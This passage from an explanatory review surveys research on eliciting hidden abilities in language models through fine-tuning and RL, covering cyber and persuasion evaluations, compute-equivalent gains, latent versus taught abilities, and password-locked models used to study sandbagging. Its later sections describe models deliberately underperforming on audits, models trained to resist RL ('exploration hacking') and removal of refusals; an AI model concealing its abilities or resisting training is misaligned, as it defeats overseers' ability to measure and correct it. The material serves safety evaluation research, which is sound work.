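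The headline gain partly reflects this effect, since the original score allowed one attempt and the improved score allowed several. Allowing several attempts is fair when an attacker can copy a program and attack it repeatedly on his own computer, but it overstates what he could do against a live system that locks accounts after a few failures. For such systems, Wei and colleagues count only one attempt, and preparation beforehand, including fine-tuning, becomes more valuable. The test set is also so small that each task is worth nearly three percentage points, and the easy tasks don't represent real attacks.

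An evaluator who only fine-tunes may therefore miss a larger gain that takes fewer resources to achieve. The results of fine-tuning also differed between the two cybersecurity studies. Supervised fine-tuning improved the Qwen model on high-school tasks, but Wallace and colleagues saw no improvement when they used it to train gpt-oss on successful examples from a precursor of o3. The models, tasks and data all differed, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

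### Post-training against model size in persuasion

Post-training can matter more than model size for some capabilities, such as political persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report three experiments in which 76,977 people in the United Kingdom talked with 19 language models about 707 political issues. They measured how much the conversations shifted people's agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale.

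Larger models were only moderately more persuasive. A tenfold increase in training compute was associated with an extra shift of about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o released some months apart differed by about 3.5 points, probably because of OpenAI's post-training, since both presumably came from the same base model. The researchers' own post-training increased persuasion by up to 51%, and better prompting increased it by up to 27%.

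Their most effective training method used a reward model, a second model trained on earlier conversations to predict which replies would persuade people. At each turn, the system generated several candidate replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. With the reward model, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, became about as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. This gain comes from the combined system, since the reward model can be added without changing the small model's weights.

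Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that actors with little computing power could build a highly persuasive system from a public model, without the safeguards of a commercial service. They also conclude that powerful actors with privileged access to the best post-training methods could gain a substantial advantage in shaping public opinion. The experiments support the first conclusion more directly, since the researchers built such a system. The second depends on what those actors keep private, which the experiments didn't examine. Both depend on whether people outside a study would hold long political conversations with a chatbot. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

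### Converting a gain into training compute

The persuasion study compared the benefit of post-training with that of a bigger model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues had earlier turned this kind of comparison into a unit of measurement in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They wanted to compare improvements on different benchmarks, where five points on one may represent far more progress than five points on another.

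The compute-equivalent gain expresses an improvement in a model's score as a multiple of its training compute. Suppose a model trained with compute C scores p, and with some improvement it scores p*. If a model without the improvement would need training compute C′ to reach p*, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. A value of 5 means that the improvement raised the score as much as using five times as much training compute would have.

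One of their examples concerns mathematics problems for which a model writes many solutions and a second model, the verifier, picks the best. An earlier method trained the verifier only on whether final answers were right. A newer one trained it on human judgements of each step, which raised the score by about eight percentage points. The conversion takes three steps:

1. Under the earlier method, a model with about 200 times more pretraining compute scored 72% instead of 52%, a gain of 20 points.
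2. Davidson and colleagues assume that the score rises by equal amounts each time compute grows by the same factor. Eight points is 8/20, or 0.4, of the observed rise.
3. The equivalent increase in compute is therefore 200^0.4, or about 8.

Training the new verifier took only about 0.001% as much compute as pretraining. That figure excludes the human labour, which Davidson and colleagues estimate at thousands of hours. Most of the improvements they reviewed had a compute-equivalent gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% as much compute as pretraining.

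The measure can also produce absurd values. If ten times more compute adds only one point on a benchmark, a five-point improvement converts to a gain of 10⁵, or 100,000. The figure is huge because scaling barely helps on that benchmark, and it is a poor measure of the improvement itself. Davidson and colleagues ran into this problem with Minerva, a model that Google made by fine-tuning PaLM on scientific papers. They estimated the gain from this fine-tuning at about 5 on two benchmarks and about 1,700 on a third, and they considered some of their highest estimates implausible.

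These figures describe models from 2023 and earlier and come from other researchers' published results. Those researchers may have chosen benchmarks on which their methods did well. Developers now also do much more post-training before release, so outsiders may be able to improve the models less, as the cybersecurity results for gpt-oss suggest. A gain of 8 on a mathematics test doesn't mean that the improved model matches one with eight times the compute on other tasks. Davidson and colleagues expected the gain to change with model size and did not extrapolate it to larger models.

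### Deciding when to stop

Testers can stop once the fine-tuned model genuinely reaches the level that the developer has defined as dangerous. If it falls short, there is no clear point at which to stop, because a different method, more data or another month of work might have succeeded. Casper and colleagues point out that testing every form of tampering would take too many resources, since even ordinary fine-tuning varies in its data, length and settings, and that safeguards that withstand some attacks fail against others.

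One solution is to stop fine-tuning when the imagined actor's budget runs out. The result then supports a specific claim, for instance that a team with $2 million and no stronger model to learn from would probably not reach the dangerous level. It doesn't support any conclusion about an actor with more money, such as a state. It is also weak evidence if the evaluators spent the budget less well than the imagined actor would have.

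Evaluators can also continue until the score stops rising. Wei and colleagues recommend increasing the number and length of attempts until performance levels off, and publishing evidence that it has. A plateau is stronger evidence of a model's full capability if several unrelated methods lead to it. In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues tried three methods in addition to RL: supervised fine-tuning, choosing among several candidate actions at each step, and repeating full attempts. They report that none of these additions improved the score by more than four points or would have brought gpt-oss up to o3's level.

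Repeated attempts could in principle go much further, and Wallace and colleagues estimated how far by fitting a curve to their results:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where p is the success rate on one attempt and α is a measure of how independent the attempts are. If α is 1, each new attempt is a fresh chance. If it is lower, the model tends to repeat its mistakes. A model with p = 20% would need seven independent attempts to reach 75%, but 367 attempts if α were about 0.31. For gpt-oss on professional CTF challenges, the fitted curve gave 367 attempts to reach 75%. The researchers thought that a well-resourced attacker might manage this when searching copied software for flaws, but that it would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. The four-point limit therefore depends on how many attempts the attacker can afford.

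A plateau also applies only to the methods that someone tried. Wallace and colleagues list several that they left out or hardly explored, including scaffolding that divides work among agents, larger and more varied training sets, and further pretraining on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They did not try this pretraining, but they had some evidence that it would bring no quick gain. OpenAI's o4-mini had been trained on about twice as much of this biology data as gpt-oss, yet the two scored similarly on biology tests once the researchers had removed both models' refusals. A plateau would not reveal an ability that the model was withholding on purpose, either.

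Since some uncertainty always remains, developers can set the threshold for action below the level they consider dangerous. Davidson and colleagues call the difference a safety buffer. They cite a 2023 Anthropic policy under which a model passed a task if it succeeded in 10% of attempts, and reached the threshold if it passed half the tasks. A developer can base the size of the buffer on how much later methods improved earlier models. For example, if the dangerous level is 60% and the best test result is 45%, the gap is 15 points. If newer methods have typically added 10 points, five remain, but if they have sometimes added 20, the buffer is too small.

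Tse and colleagues recommend lower thresholds for open-weight models than for models behind a company's service, because the developer of an open-weight model can't monitor its use or withdraw access. They say simulated tampering gives tighter upper bounds on worst-case behaviour, but these bounds are only the best results found, so developers still need a buffer.

Developers also need to update the buffer after release, as methods improve. The conclusion about gpt-oss, for example, is based on what OpenAI's researchers could do with it in mid-2025. A developer that repeats the test a year later can no longer withdraw the model, but it can warn the people who defend against misuse and set a more realistic buffer for its next release.

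## Telling a revealed ability from a newly taught one

Suppose two laboratories fine-tune different open-weight models for the same task, and both models' scores rise from 20% to 70%. One model already had the ability in latent form, and the other learned it from the training data. The two cases support different conclusions about who else could reach 70%, even though the scores are identical.

If the ability was latent, any of many small sets of examples would probably have brought it out. Anyone with the weights can then bring it out with little effort, and the published 20% seriously underestimated what the released model could do. If the ability was taught, the main obstacle is getting the data. A group without the data may stay near 20%, while a group that has it could probably teach the ability to other models of similar quality. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable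 Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about safety, noting that actors with few resources may be able to elicit a latent ability, whereas the barrier to a taught one is higher and more predictable.

The distinction also affects how developers can respond. Keeping expert demonstrations secret helps stop people from teaching a model an ability that requires them, but does almost nothing to stop people from drawing out a latent one. Many gains are probably partly latent and partly taught, so evaluators do better to estimate how much of a gain was latent than to classify all of it as one or the other.

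### Four tests

An evaluator can start by training separate copies of the model on 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 examples. If ten examples produce most of the gain, they probably didn't teach the ability, since ten worked chemistry problems can't cover the content of a chemistry course. But they can show the model what kind of answer the task calls for. Donoway and colleagues use the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all possible replies. If a model has eight equally likely ways of responding and an example fits only one of them, that example provides log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, which is enough to identify the intended way.

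*Bits That Count* reports that eliciting an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, in experiments on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. Sometimes a single example was enough to elicit the ability, as it can be for abilities that researchers have hidden on purpose.

Evaluators can also limit how much of the model they change. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, researchers trained only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters and recovered up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning. With thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, they recovered 95%. They present this method only as a possible way to tell elicitation from teaching. A small change to the weights suggests that training supplied little, but teaching the model a single new fact would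 also take only a small change.

Another test is whether the gain carries over to subtopics that the training left out. For example, an evaluator could train a model on African capitals and test it on Asian ones. The African capitals don't imply the Asian ones, so if the Asian score rises too, the model probably knew those capitals already, and training changed only how it responds. The test is less informative for skills, because a newly taught rule also works on new cases. A model that has just learned to carry digits in three-digit sums may also be able to do four-digit sums.

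Evaluators can also sample the original model many times and look for correct answers. Even rare successes are evidence of a latent ability if the answer is hard to guess. On a question with four options, random guessing will almost certainly be right at least once in 50 tries. Finding no correct answers is weaker evidence that the ability is absent, because a model that gives the right answer in 1% of samples has about a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of never giving it in 50.

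The last test is to fine-tune a control model, one known to lack the ability, on the same data. If the control gains as much, the data can account for the whole gain. If it gains much less, the model under test probably already had the ability or relevant background. The two models need to be similar in size and general skill, since a weaker model may learn less from any data. The best control is a copy trained without the relevant material. Developers that filter their pretraining data, as OpenAI did with biology for gpt-oss, can produce one most easily.

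Donoway and colleagues outline an experiment that reverses this comparison by adding the missing background. They taught models a skill such as multiplication before measuring a task that depended on it. Training on the task then looked like elicitation instead of teaching, and it needed roughly 10 to 100 times less information. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between two unrelated models, because the researchers changed what the model knew.

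### Excess description length

The number of examples is a crude measure of what training supplied, because one example may be a single word and another may be pages of expert reasoning. Donoway and colleagues count bits instead. Their measure, excess description length (EDL), takes four steps:

1. Before the model trains on an example, record the probability p that it gives to the correct answer, or label. The cost of that label is −log₂ p bits. A label with a probability of 25% costs 2 bits, and one with a probability of 87% costs 0.2 bits.
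2. Train on the example, then repeat for the next one. The sum of the costs over all n examples, each taken when the model first meets it, is the prequential minimum description length (MDL).
3. Finish training, with more passes through the data if they help. Measure the final model's average cost per label, L, on new examples from the same source.
4. Subtract what the final model would still need for n new labels: EDL = MDL − nL.

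Donoway and colleagues explain the formula with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of the model and the same questions. Only Alice has the answers. She sends them one at a time in a code based on the model's current predictions, so a likely answer takes few bits. After each answer, both train their copies in the same way. Bob ends up with the same trained model as Alice, and the answers have taken MDL bits in total to send. New answers from the same source would still take L bits each under the final model. Subtracting L bits per answer from the total leaves the information that training has moved from the data into the model and that helps on new questions.

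For example, two models might each need 2 bits per label before training on 1,000 labeled examples. The first stays at 2 bits for 20 examples, then drops to 0.2 for the rest, so its MDL is 20 × 2 + 980 × 0.2 = 236 bits. After training, it would need 1,000 × 0.2 = 200 bits for as many new labels, so its EDL is 36 bits. The second improves steadily from 2 bits to 0.2 over all 1,000 examples. It averages 1.1 bits per label, so its MDL is about 1,100 bits and its EDL is about 900 bits. The first model's training looks like elicitation and the second's looks like teaching, even though both models start and finish at the same level.

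However, no fixed number of bits separates a revealed ability from a newly taught one. Teaching a model one random seven-digit number takes about 23 bits, fewer than the 36 above, even though the model had no latent knowledge of it. Donoway and colleagues therefore also look at how EDL per example changes as the training set grows. If the ability is latent, EDL per example falls from the start. The 36 bits in the illustration come to 0.36 bits per example over 100 examples and 0.036 over 1,000, because the later examples add nothing to the total.

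When training teaches an ability with many separate parts, EDL per example rises at first. A model that has learned 10 of 500 facts will still do badly on a test that draws on all 500. In a simplified model with K equally common parts, each learned from one example, EDL per example peaks at about 1.79K examples, or roughly 900 for 500 parts. It then falls because most new examples repeat parts the model already knows. An evaluator who tests only large training sets could see just the decline and mistake a taught ability for a latent one. Donoway and colleagues report that the two patterns held on arithmetic and reasoning tasks for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

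Learning the answer format can also look like elicitation. A model may quickly learn to write "The answer is X" while still getting X wrong, which produces an early dip in EDL per example. Evaluators can avoid this by computing EDL only on the answer itself or by teaching the format beforehand.

The theory assumes that training and test examples are independent draws from the same source. The proof that EDL is never negative on average also assumes that each training update, on average, does not make the model worse on new examples. A high learning rate or too much training can break this condition. An evaluator has to check these assumptions. A useful check is to assign the labels at random, which leaves the model nothing general to learn, so its EDL should be close to zero.

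EDL also depends on the training method. If a lower learning rate delayed the drop in the illustration from the 20th example to the 200th, the same latent ability would give an EDL of 360 bits instead of 36. Evaluators should therefore compare EDL across models or tasks only when the training method is the same, and a high EDL from poorly tuned training is weak evidence that the training taught the ability.

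EDL can also understate rare abilities, because it is based on average performance across the test. A rule that matters for 1% of questions contributes only 1% of its benefit to the average. A dangerous ability could be this rare, so safety evaluators would need to test for it separately. Because EDL measures only how well a model predicts answers, it doesn't distinguish understanding the subject from exploiting statistical patterns. Donoway and colleagues have so far developed the theory only for supervised fine-tuning.

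### Learning facts about medical terms

Isolated facts suit these tests because a model can seldom work one out from another. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, used the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary for the signs and symptoms of disease. Each term has an identifier, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia.

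Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned on 800 terms and their identifiers, with five wordings of each question. Before fine-tuning, it could correctly give 22 of the identifiers, or 2.8%. After 20 passes through the training data, it had learned 71.9%.

A term counted as latent knowledge if at least one of 50 answers sampled from the original model was right. Luck can explain few of these successes, because 50 random guesses among the ontology's 18,961 concepts would include the right one only about 0.3% of the time.

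| | Latent terms | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Learned after 20 passes | 98.4% | 69.7% |
| Average time to learn a term | 2.9 passes | 11.4 passes |
| Fastest learning | 21.1% of terms per pass | 9.7% of terms per pass |

(The paper's discussion gives the share learned as 100% and 60%, which conflicts with its results.) Latent knowledge also varied in degree. The model needed an average of one pass to learn terms for which at least 10% of samples were correct, and 3.4 passes for terms with fewer correct samples. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi found that latent knowledge was the strongest predictor of how fast the model learned a term, even after accounting for how often terms and identifiers appear in the medical literature.

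Most of the gain nevertheless seems to have come from teaching. The overall figure of 71.9% implies that only about 8% of the terms were latent, so roughly nine in ten of the identifiers the model knew by the end had not appeared in any of the 50 samples. Some were probably latent at a level too low for 50 samples to detect, but the model took about four times as long on average to learn these terms, which fits teaching better. An evaluator who knew only that the score had risen from 2.8% to 71.9% might have concluded that the model had known most of the identifiers all along.

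For the carry-over test, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi used the Gene Ontology, a vocabulary for what genes do. They trained the model on 400 terms and withheld another 400, of which it already knew 21. At any point during training, the model got only 22 (5.8%) of the remaining 379 right. These were mostly among the 40 or so withheld terms that the original model had got right in at least one of 50 samples. Fine-tuning could bring out a few facts that were not in the training data, but mainly ones the original model already showed some knowledge of.

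Fine-tuning also made the model lose facts. Of the 43 Gene Ontology terms it got right at the start, it later got 24 wrong at least once, and it was more likely to lose withheld terms than trained ones. An evaluator who looks only at the total score on withheld topics could miss latent knowledge that fine-tuning revealed, because losses can offset the gains.

The study tested one model and varied only one training setting, the number of passes. Earlier work that Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi cite suggests that up to 100 passes might teach nearly all such terms. Latent and taught facts could then reach similar final scores, and only the speed of learning would distinguish them. The method is also harder to apply to reasoning, where a model may be partly right or reach a correct answer through faulty steps.

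### Does RL add reasoning ability?

In RL for reasoning, a program usually scores the model's attempts by checking the final answer or running tests on the code, and the model sees no worked solutions. Researchers call this RL with verifiable rewards. They disagree about whether it gives a model new reasoning abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, using pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. The RL-trained models were ahead with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points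 ahead at 128 attempts.

RL can make a model much more useful for someone who wants one answer while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose the original model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and RL raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the original model will almost certainly solve both, while the RL-trained model can solve only A.

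Yue and colleagues saw this trade-off during training. In one run, the single-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the score with 256 attempts allowed gradually fell. On AIME24, a set of competition problems, the original model could solve nearly every problem that the RL-trained model solved. It also gave a high probability to the RL-trained model's written solutions, which suggests it could have produced them itself, although the researchers checked only two problems.

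The main objection is that a model given hundreds of attempts may reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. On this measure, RL-trained models did better than the original models at every number of attempts.

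To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions themselves. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they examined the 25 problems that the original model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, and found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of them. On AIME24, they found one for five of six problems, after excluding one unclear case. These checks show that the original model's rare successes were often genuine, but they cover too few problems to rule out that guessing affected the overall comparison. The same pattern appeared in the programming results, which are harder to explain by luck because a program must pass every test.

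Even if the pattern is real, it may not hold for every kind of training. The experiments used public training methods and models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the researchers left open whether much more RL would change the result. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) also concludes that current methods mainly preserve the range of problems a model can solve. But it acknowledges a rival view that this happens only in fields where the original model was already well trained, and that RL can add much more in other fields.

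### When RL can combine existing skills

Some of the strongest evidence that RL can teach new abilities comes from tasks that combine simpler skills. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) compared models before and after RL, with up to 512 attempts per problem. When the model already had the component skills, the RL-trained version stayed ahead even at large numbers of attempts, which suggests that it had learned combinations the earlier model could not reach by repeated sampling. When the component skills were insufficient, the earlier model caught up by 32 attempts, so RL had only made existing solutions more frequent.

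Qu's *Primitives and Paths* (2026) proposes that both sides may be right about models in different states, because what RL can do depends on whether the model has the component skills and whether it ever produces a complete solution. Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applying F and then G to 12345 gives 23451 and then 53451. Each problem required two to four operations, including both F and G.

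Qu gave small models different preparatory training and then the same RL, which rewarded only fully correct solutions. The scores below are for 150 new problems, before and after RL.

| Model | Preparatory training | One attempt | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | F and G, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
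| Qwen3-1.7B | F and G, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | F and G separately | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 50.0% |

Qwen3-1.7B could perform each operation almost perfectly, but RL could not teach it to combine them because the model never produced a complete solution to reward. After training on 100 examples that combined them, the model succeeded occasionally, and RL then raised its score with both one attempt and 64. After 300 examples, it could already solve most problems within 64 attempts, so RL mainly helped it solve them more reliably.

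Gemma's result suggests that the sampling test can miss an ability. Before RL, Gemma had solved none of the 150 new problems in 64 attempts each, so an evaluator might have concluded that it lacked the ability. But Qu then found that Gemma had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those rare successes were apparently enough for RL to succeed.

Testing each component separately can also mislead. Qu trained Qwen3-1.7B on F and then on 300 combined examples, so the model saw G only as part of a combination. The model failed when asked to perform G alone, so an evaluator who tested it that way would have wrongly concluded that it lacked G. But it sometimes used G correctly within a complete solution, and after RL it solved 37.6% of the problems within 64 attempts, up from 3.3%.

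These experiments use small models and artificial tasks, and Qu does not claim that measuring component skills predicts the result better than sampling complete solutions. Real problems rarely divide into two known operations, and a model may solve a problem in a way the evaluator did not expect.

The choice of training problems also affects what RL can achieve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that ordinary RL has nothing to reward on problems a model always fails, although these are the problems that most need new reasoning. It argues that a curriculum, a planned sequence of training tasks, can extend the range of problems a model can solve. Earlier training may matter too. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Qu, applying RL directly to partly pretrained models could improve both single-attempt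 and many-attempt scores, whereas supervised fine-tuning followed by RL tended to narrow the model's range of answers.

RL can improve a model with very small updates, which is further evidence that it can rely heavily on what the model already contains. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) reports that updates of less than one kilobyte often came close to the performance of full fine-tuning, but only with RL on large models. An update this small has little room for new facts or worked solutions. It could still contain a short instruction for combining existing skills, so the result does not show that the large model could already solve the problems.

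When estimating hidden capabilities, what other people would need to repeat a gain often matters more than whether the ability counts as new. If RL raised the score without example solutions, anyone with the weights, suitable problems, a way to check answers and enough compute could probably do the same. Qwen3-1.7B needed 100 combined examples before RL had any effect, so the failure of RL alone did not show that the ability would be very hard to produce. Yue and colleagues found that training on a stronger model's outputs can give a model abilities it originally lacked, so a gain from such training is weak evidence about the original model.

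## Abilities that fine-tuning fails to find

If fine-tuning raises a model's score, the evaluator has a higher lower bound on the model's ability. When the score doesn't rise, the model may lack the ability, or the training may have failed to bring it out. This null result is stronger evidence that the ability is absent when the training would probably have brought it out if the model had it.

Suppose an evaluator is 30% confident that a model has some hidden ability. If fine-tuning would bring it out nine times in ten, and never improves performance when the ability is absent, a null result lowers that confidence to about 4%. If fine-tuning would work only one time in ten, a null result is very weak evidence and lowers confidence only to about 28%.

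Measuring this success rate requires models that certainly have a hidden ability. Researchers know of few natural examples, so they make their own.

### Password-locked models

Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned models to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker model when it did not. Their default password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", which they placed before and after the problem. They also trained the models to answer weakly when the password was wrong, so that only the right one would unlock the ability.

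The experimenters know how much performance is hidden because they can measure the model with and without the password. They then test how much of that difference an elicitation method recovers without using the password. If a locked model scores 10% without the password and 50% with it, a method that raises the score to 40% has recovered three-quarters of the hidden performance.

Locked models stand in for models that sandbag, meaning that they conceal what they can do. A developer could train a model to do badly on an auditor's tests, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions, or a model might underperform to pursue its own goal. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) add in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a developer could accidentally cause sandbagging by trying to remove a dangerous ability but only hiding it.

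### Unlocking with demonstrations

Greenblatt and colleagues trained open-weight models of about seven billion parameters to perform poorly on several tasks unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden performance by fine-tuning the models on example answers. In programming and mathematics, a single demonstration written by GPT-4 often recovered most of the hidden performance, and further examples brought the models close to their scores with the password.

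Fine-tuning took a few hundred examples to recover most of the performance on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. This may be because each answer is a single letter, which gives a model much less to learn from than a page of code and is easier to memorise.

A third kind of long answer was an explanation of why a piece of code is wrong. Here the locked model never reached the score it got with the password, no matter how many reference explanations it was trained on. It came close when the researchers instead used explanations from the strong model it had learned to imitate. The shortfall therefore came from the reference explanations, which the locked model probably could not imitate well. A real auditor would have neither the strong model's explanations nor the password, and could easily mistake the lower score for the model's limit.

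Poor demonstrations also limited how much performance fine-tuning recovered. Locked models trained on examples from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their own full performance, and adding examples did not close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of a 2024 evaluation in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

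### Unlocking with rewards

An evaluator who lacks good demonstrations but can recognise correct answers can use RL. In one method, Greenblatt and colleagues ran 50 rounds, each time generating 640 answers and training the model on the best 64. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and code explanation. It worked less well in mathematics because the locked model imitated a weak model that hardly ever solved a problem, which left few correct answers to reward. RL could not unlock a model trained to output random text. Fine-tuning on a few mediocre demonstrations before RL often helped.

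RL can also appear to be failing shortly before it succeeds. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted puzzles from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots by the coloured patterns on their tapes. They invented a programming language for the solutions, so no model could have seen a solution in that language in pretraining. On one family of puzzles, the open-weight model Qwen3-4B-Instruct found no correct program in 128 attempts per puzzle, and RL that rewarded only fully correct programs made no progress.

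The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed. The partial scores rose for about 100 training steps and levelled off, with fewer than 0.01% of programs fully correct. They also took a model that had trained briefly with partial credit and went back to rewarding only complete solutions. The model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 steps, and then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

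An evaluator could have reported a null result after the 128 attempts, after ordinary RL, when the partial scores levelled off, or at step 400 of the final run. The original model may have lacked the ability, since Sun and colleagues interpret their result as the model learning something new through RL. But any of these reports would have underestimated what someone with the weights could train the model to do.

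*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) explains such delays mathematically. When training problems vary in length, a model masters the short ones first and may then spend a long time with almost no reward on the next length. The few rewards it gets come mostly from lucky guesses, which do not guide training usefully. Once the model begins to produce correct solutions, its success rate rises quickly. A flat reward curve is therefore poor evidence that more training would not help.

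RL can also fail because a model resists it. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) report training models to resist RL.

### Mistaking a gain for proof of hiding

Evaluators can also make the opposite error, treating a large gain as proof that a model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues tested how well people can tell whether a model is sandbagging. One team prepared five models, two of which, Cedar and Oak, were password-locked versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that imitated a much smaller model. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of test, while Oak underperformed only on capture-the-flag challenges. A second team had to identify the locked models.

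When allowed to train the models, the second team fine-tuned each on one correct solution to a test question, passing over it many times and keeping the version that scored best. A single demonstration of the same kind of task was enough to bring both locked models above their scores with the password. (The result for Oak comes from a later analysis, because the team ran out of time.)

Demonstrations of other tasks were much less reliable. Training Cedar on one science question raised its capture-the-flag score by 17 percentage points and its tic-tac-toe score by 41. Oak's capture-the-flag score hardly moved unless the demonstration was a capture-the-flag challenge. Greenblatt and colleagues had seen better transfer, and could often unlock one subject with examples from another, even when each subject had its own password. An evaluator can't count on such transfer, so a null result from training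 on a harmless substitute is weak evidence about whether the model can do the dangerous task.

Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests did not help either. Refusals fell almost to zero, but no locked model improved and most scores dropped. Earlier studies had unlocked models in this way, often with training data more similar to the test.

The models that hid nothing also improved. One gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and the team still suspected it of sandbagging. An ordinary model that the team knew to be honest gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. At tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100% because the computer opponent always replied the same way, so a model could win by repeating the demonstrated moves.

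Even when a model is sandbagging, the gain from fine-tuning can exaggerate how much it hid. Training on one demonstration raised Oak's capture-the-flag score by about 35 points, but the password raised it by only 13, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than undoing the lock. Choosing the best of several versions by their test scores probably also inflated the gains. The team classified only two of the five models correctly.

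Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, and they recommend that developers train models on the task being evaluated as a precaution. This training is enough for estimating capability, because the estimate doesn't require knowing why the original score was low. Accusing a model or its developer of hiding something requires other evidence.

### Abilities beyond human judgement

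All the successful methods so far relied on someone who could produce or recognise a good answer. If a model's hidden ability exceeds what people can demonstrate, supervised fine-tuning teaches it to imitate answers worse than it could give. If people can't grade the answers either, RL may reward whatever looks convincing.

Many tasks have answers that can be checked even if no human can produce them. For example, a program can verify a formal mathematical proof that no human could have found. When fine-tuning fails to find an ability, the result is most informative for tasks like these. It is least informative for open-ended work such as judging which research programme will matter in ten years, where nobody can write good example answers and the outcome arrives too late to use as a reward.

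Researchers have proposed two ways around the problem. Easy-to-hard generalisation trains a model on easy questions with known answers, in the hope that the training will also work for hard ones. Unsupervised elicitation uses no known answers and instead looks for answers that are consistent with one another according to the model. Both have done well on standard test sets. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) asked whether they would still do well under conditions more like those of real tasks beyond human ability.

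They used Llama 3.1 models to judge statements whose correct labels they knew but withheld from the unsupervised methods, and introduced three complications:

- The data contained a feature more prominent to the model than truth. Asked whether political statements were factually correct, most methods sorted them by political leaning.
- The training examples were lopsided. In a test of detecting malicious computer commands, for instance, 99% or all of the examples were safe.
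- Some questions had no definite answer. The researchers mixed mathematical solutions with political opinions, on which a good method should report low confidence.

No technique reliably did well on any of these. Combining easy-to-hard training with unsupervised methods, or pooling several unsupervised predictors, helped only partly. The models in these experiments had to give immediate true-or-false judgements, so models that reason at length might do better. But the results give an evaluator little reason to trust a null result on a task that nobody can demonstrate or grade.

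### Do locked models resemble natural failures?

Password-locked models are probably easier to unlock than many models whose abilities are hidden for other reasons. The lock can depend simply on whether a sentence is present, whereas a natural failure may depend on the context in complicated ways. Greenblatt and colleagues usually trained a model to do well on the test task before locking it, which may have made good answers unusually easy to elicit. They also trained the weak model to imitate the strong one, so its answers gave RL a usable starting point.

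Locked models can regain some of their hidden ability for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the elicitation. On two of the four main tasks, Greenblatt and colleagues slightly improved locked models by training them on the weak model's answers, which should have taught them nothing. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that supplying the beginning of a locked model's response partly restores the hidden ability without training.

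Greenblatt and colleagues trained very small models to be locked from the start, to test whether the locks were weak because fine-tuning had added them late. The task was to apply a sequence of simple functions to some numbers. Unlocking these models took two to four times as many examples as unlocking models locked afterwards, but still only a small number. This is some evidence that the main results do not depend on the lock being superficial, though an 18-million-parameter model trained on an artificial task is very different from current systems.

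Sandbagging can be harder to detect in a password-locked model than in a model that has to work out when to underperform. The latter may reveal its plan in its written reasoning, while a password-locked model underperforms out of habit and reveals nothing. But a model that reasons about its situation might also adapt to the training. Taylor and colleagues therefore leave open whether real sandbagging would be easier or harder to detect, and they warn against assuming that elicitation will work as well on future models.

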